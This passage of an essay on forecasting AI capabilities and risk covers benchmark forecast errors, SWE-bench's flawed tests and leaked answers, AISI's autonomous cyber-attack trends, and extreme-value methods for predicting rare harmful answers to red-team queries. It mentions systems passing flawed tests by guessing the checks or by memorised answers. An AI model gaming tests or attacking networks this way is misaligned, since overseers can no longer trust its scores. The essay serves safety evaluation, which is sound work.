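| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high for programming and 16 points too low for hacking. The forecast for RE-Bench was even further off, although the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. All three forecasts use the same trend in Elo ratings. Faster Elo growth would have raised all of them, so it can't explain why one was too high and the others too low. At least some of the error must come from the curves that convert Elo into scores, or from the scaffolds.

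The low forecast for programming missed by much more. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run of current AI systems on one plain scaffold with the same prompt for each. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues had used a different scaffold. But they had expected tuning to add 33 points in January 2026, and the best overall result was only about 4 points above the best plain-scaffold result. A year earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33% on their scaffold and 62% on the best public one, so newer systems apparently gained much less from a better scaffold.

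Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals with their forecast dates. They expected a tuned system to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The highest developer-reported score by mid-April 2026 was 87.6%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, an aggregator page. By 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which reports independent runs on a plain scaffold, showed 97%. The milestone therefore came a little late but well inside the interval. AI systems matched the human experts on RE-Bench about a year before the central date of December 2026. This was also inside the forecast interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and would have been hard to miss.

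*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the same programming benchmark for mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Across all of *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions, the 2026 review estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

### When a benchmark stops measuring the skill

In February 2026, a month after the date of those forecast scores, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to another benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the AI systems or the tasks were at fault. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that the benchmark's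 problems and solutions had increasingly leaked into training data.

These percentages amount to at least 82 flawed tasks out of 500. Epoch AI had earlier cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and added that the many AI systems it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems. If OpenAI's count is right, the later scores are surprisingly high. Claude Opus 5 leads the Vals AI ranking with 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. A system can pass a flawed task by guessing what a badly written test checks for or by having seen the answer in training, but neither would help it fix an unfamiliar program.

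A forecast of 97% for September 2026 would have been correct, but a safety planner could have inferred less about programming ability from it than from the same score in 2024. Cross-validation can't detect this problem because it tests candidate models only against benchmark scores. If leaked answers make those scores rise faster, cross-validation favors the model that best predicts the inflated scores.

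Changes in procedure cause similar problems. The *SWE-bench Verified* page on Epoch AI's site labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade to Epoch AI's scaffold in February 2026. The same AI system may score higher after the upgrade than before it, and a broken line fitted to scores from both periods would put a break at the upgrade. The audit *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became a study of the data after its author found that new benchmark versions didn't always preserve the scale, evaluation protocols changed, and many observations came from a few sources.

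Even a sound metric can grow as predicted while the quantity that matters does not. The forecast in *AI 2027* depended on AI systems speeding up AI research. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the original forecast. But the speed-up of research was behind schedule, mainly because the starting estimate was too high.

### The cyber trend that changed twice

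The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking, which is closer to a hazard than general programming. Its tasks ask AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained targets. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task that AI systems could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

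A doubling time of eight months means growing 2.8-fold in a year, and 4.7 months means growing 5.9-fold. Someone planning a year ahead in November would have expected less than half the growth that the February estimate implied.

The February estimate looked stable when AISI left out any single AI system. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 per year. This shows that no single system determined the result, but not that the next systems will follow the trend, because every refit assumes a single exponential. AISI describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a law, and said in May that it was unclear whether the two new systems were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

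The test conditions also limit what the trend can support. AISI gives each system at most 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task. Without this cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In other experiments AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects even more would help. An attacker has no reason to stay under the cap. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so its horizon is at the limit of what the suite can measure.

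AISI's two cyber ranges are more realistic simulations in which an AI system has to carry out a long attack on a small company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no system had solved before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the second success rate runs from 11% to 60%. An earlier version had done worse, so a test result can become outdated without a new release. In both ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold and nobody defends the network. AISI says its evidence can't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

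### Where the danger begins

On an exponential trend, if a dangerous attack requires a horizon ten times as long as the forecaster assumed, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 27 months at AISI's November rate and 16 months at its February rate. If the true threshold is a tenth of the assumed one, the danger arrives earlier by the same amount. A factor of ten is not extreme, given that Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 10 years and Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

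Developers' own danger levels are easier to check, but they depend on how a company words and applies its policy. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On the last of these, many respondents had argued that AI systems wouldn't invent truly novel threats, but OpenAI's criterion also covered systems that give meaningful help to people with basic training.

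One event happening after forecasters gave it a 30% chance doesn't prove the forecast was bad. Still, the same people had predicted most of the benchmarks well, but this didn't show them which part of the criterion a system would meet first. They also gave a 40% chance to a higher rating for persuasion, but that question was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

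Many safety claims concern how often an AI system does something harmful, and testers often see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures, so the test result doesn't rule out that many.

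| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Even the result in the last row does not guarantee a million uses without a failure. If the failure rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in those uses is 63%. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 58 million trials without a failure.

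Correlation between trials weakens the bound. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 prompts, and attempts at the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 55 and the bound rises to roughly 5%. The calculation also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

A Bayesian analysis gives a single estimate instead of a bound, but with no failures that estimate depends heavily on the prior. Davidson's formula from the last section applies here with trials in place of years. After 300 trials without a failure, someone who started with a 1 in 2 chance of failure on the first trial ends at 1 in 302. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 ends at 1 in 10,300, so the trials barely change that person's estimate.

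### Extrapolating to the worst query

Extreme-value methods try to get more information from the same number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that an AI system's answers are partly random. A query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability $p$. It measures how close a query came to succeeding, which a single answer can't show.

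Their method converts each $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ does. It then assumes that among the highest scores, the share of queries $S$ above a given score falls exponentially:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

The analyst fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it. To find the worst query to expect among $n$, the analyst sets $S=1/n$ and solves for $\psi$. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor.

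For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of queries | $-\log p$ of the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
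| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

An evaluation that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI system wrote 100,000 questions designed to draw out one piece of harmful information. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The rival method was a log-normal distribution fitted to all the evaluation questions, not just the ten worst.

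| | Extreme-value line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the share of queries above a danger level | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |

The log-normal's error in predicting the share of dangerous queries grew as the evaluation set got larger. This is probably because the fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and adding more of them makes a wrong estimate of the tail more precise without correcting it.

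The better method's average error was a factor of 50, but the errors were very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities in this test were tiny because they concerned one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

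The method depends on the shape of the tail. In extreme-value theory, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, in which the tail falls exponentially. They justify this by analogy with the scaling laws that relate training compute to prediction error, and by the fit to their data. A heavier tail would make the worst query in a large deployment more dangerous than the line predicts, while a bounded tail would make the scores level off. An analyst could fit all three types and average them, but with only ten points the weights would depend mostly on the prior. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test the tail type and add uncertainty estimates.

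The evaluation may also miss the real tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual trigger that makes the AI system comply. There is a 98% chance that 1,000 evaluation queries contain no such trigger, in which case the ten highest scores give no information about it. Among 100,000 deployment queries, there is an 86% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, and drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt or users who put the system to new uses.

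Estimating the elicitation probabilities is a separate problem. If a query draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, testers who sample 500 answers will see no harmful one 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an unsafe version of the AI system, which gives harmful answers often, and reweight each answer by how much less likely the original system is to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This gives better data for a given query but doesn't show which queries people will send.

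### How toxicologists use an averaged curve

Food regulators have long faced a similar problem when setting safe intakes of chemicals. Their experiments have only a handful of dose groups, and several dose-response curves usually fit the data about equally well. In its 2022 guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends Bayesian model averaging over a standard set of curves. The average gives a benchmark dose, at which a harmful effect becomes more common by a chosen amount, such as 10%. Regulators then work from the lower end of the interval around that dose. The interval accounts for both the noise in the data and the disagreement between the curves.

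Risk assessors don't treat even the lower bound on the benchmark dose as safe for people. By default they divide it by 100, using a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. If the benchmark dose is 12 mg per kilogram of body weight and its lower bound is 5, the daily limit is 0.05 mg per kilogram. Most of the caution in this example comes from the factor of 100, which can't be obtained by fitting a curve.

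AI forecasters could copy this separation by averaging the curves, taking an early date instead of the central one, and then adding an explicit margin for the gap between tests and the real world. On an exponential trend, a safety factor translates into lead time. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, acting when measured horizons are a tenth of the supposed danger level gains 16 months, and acting at a hundredth gains 31.

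But the comparison fails in several ways. The benchmark dose is normally within or near the tested range, so toxicologists mostly interpolate. If the curves disagree at that dose, they can run another experiment there, whereas nobody can yet test an AI system from 2029. Experimenters also assign animals to doses at random, while AI systems share developers, methods and training data.

Safety factors are also harder to justify in AI safety than in toxicology. Toxicologists can base them on data comparing the effects of many chemicals in animals and in people. AI safety has no comparable record of test results and later harm, so a factor of 10 or 100 would be a guess. Attackers also search for the prompts that work, while chemical exposure involves no similar search for the most sensitive people.

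### Why a decision may need both dates

Suppose one candidate model predicts that AI systems will reach a danger level in 2027 and has 20% of the weight, while the other predicts 2031 and has 80%. The mean date is 2030.2, which neither model predicts. A forecast that reports only the mean omits the 20% chance of 2027.

Suppose a government has to decide when its safeguards will be ready. It loses 1 unit for each year they are ready too early, and $L$ units if they are ready too late, no matter how late.

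| Safeguards ready in | Cost if the danger comes in 2027 | Cost if it comes in 2031 | Expected cost if $L=10$ | Expected cost if $L=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2030.2 | $L$ | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 2031 | $L$ | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Planning for the mean date is never the best choice here, because it is too late if the danger comes in 2027, just as planning for 2031 is, and it also wastes money if the danger comes in 2031. The mean would be the right target if losses grew with the square of the error in both directions, so that being three years late was as bad as being three years early, but few safety problems are like that.

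The right choice depends on $L$, the loss from being late. With a 20% weight on 2027, being ready in 2027 is best if $L$ exceeds 16 units. The threshold is 36 units at a 10% weight and 9.3 at 30%. A government that puts $L$ at 100 should prepare for 2027 under any of these weights, so it has no need to argue about them further. At $L=15$ the choice depends on the weights, which may be no more reliable than the judgements behind them.

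Unequal losses also affect how analysts should score estimates of rare failures. An estimate that is too low can lead to a dangerous system being approved, while one that is too high wastes auditing effort. After 300 clean trials, the observed failure rate is zero, but using that as the estimate incurs an infinite penalty under the log score if a failure ever happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that stay finite at zero and let the analyst penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The scores are still proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average.

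Caution should enter the calculation only once. A forecaster who raises the weight on 2027 from 20% to 40% because an early danger would be worse has already allowed for the losses. If the government then applies its own estimate of $L$, the loss from preparing too late, it would prepare for 2027 whenever $L$ exceeded 6 units, although the threshold should be 16 units under the forecaster's real belief of 20%.
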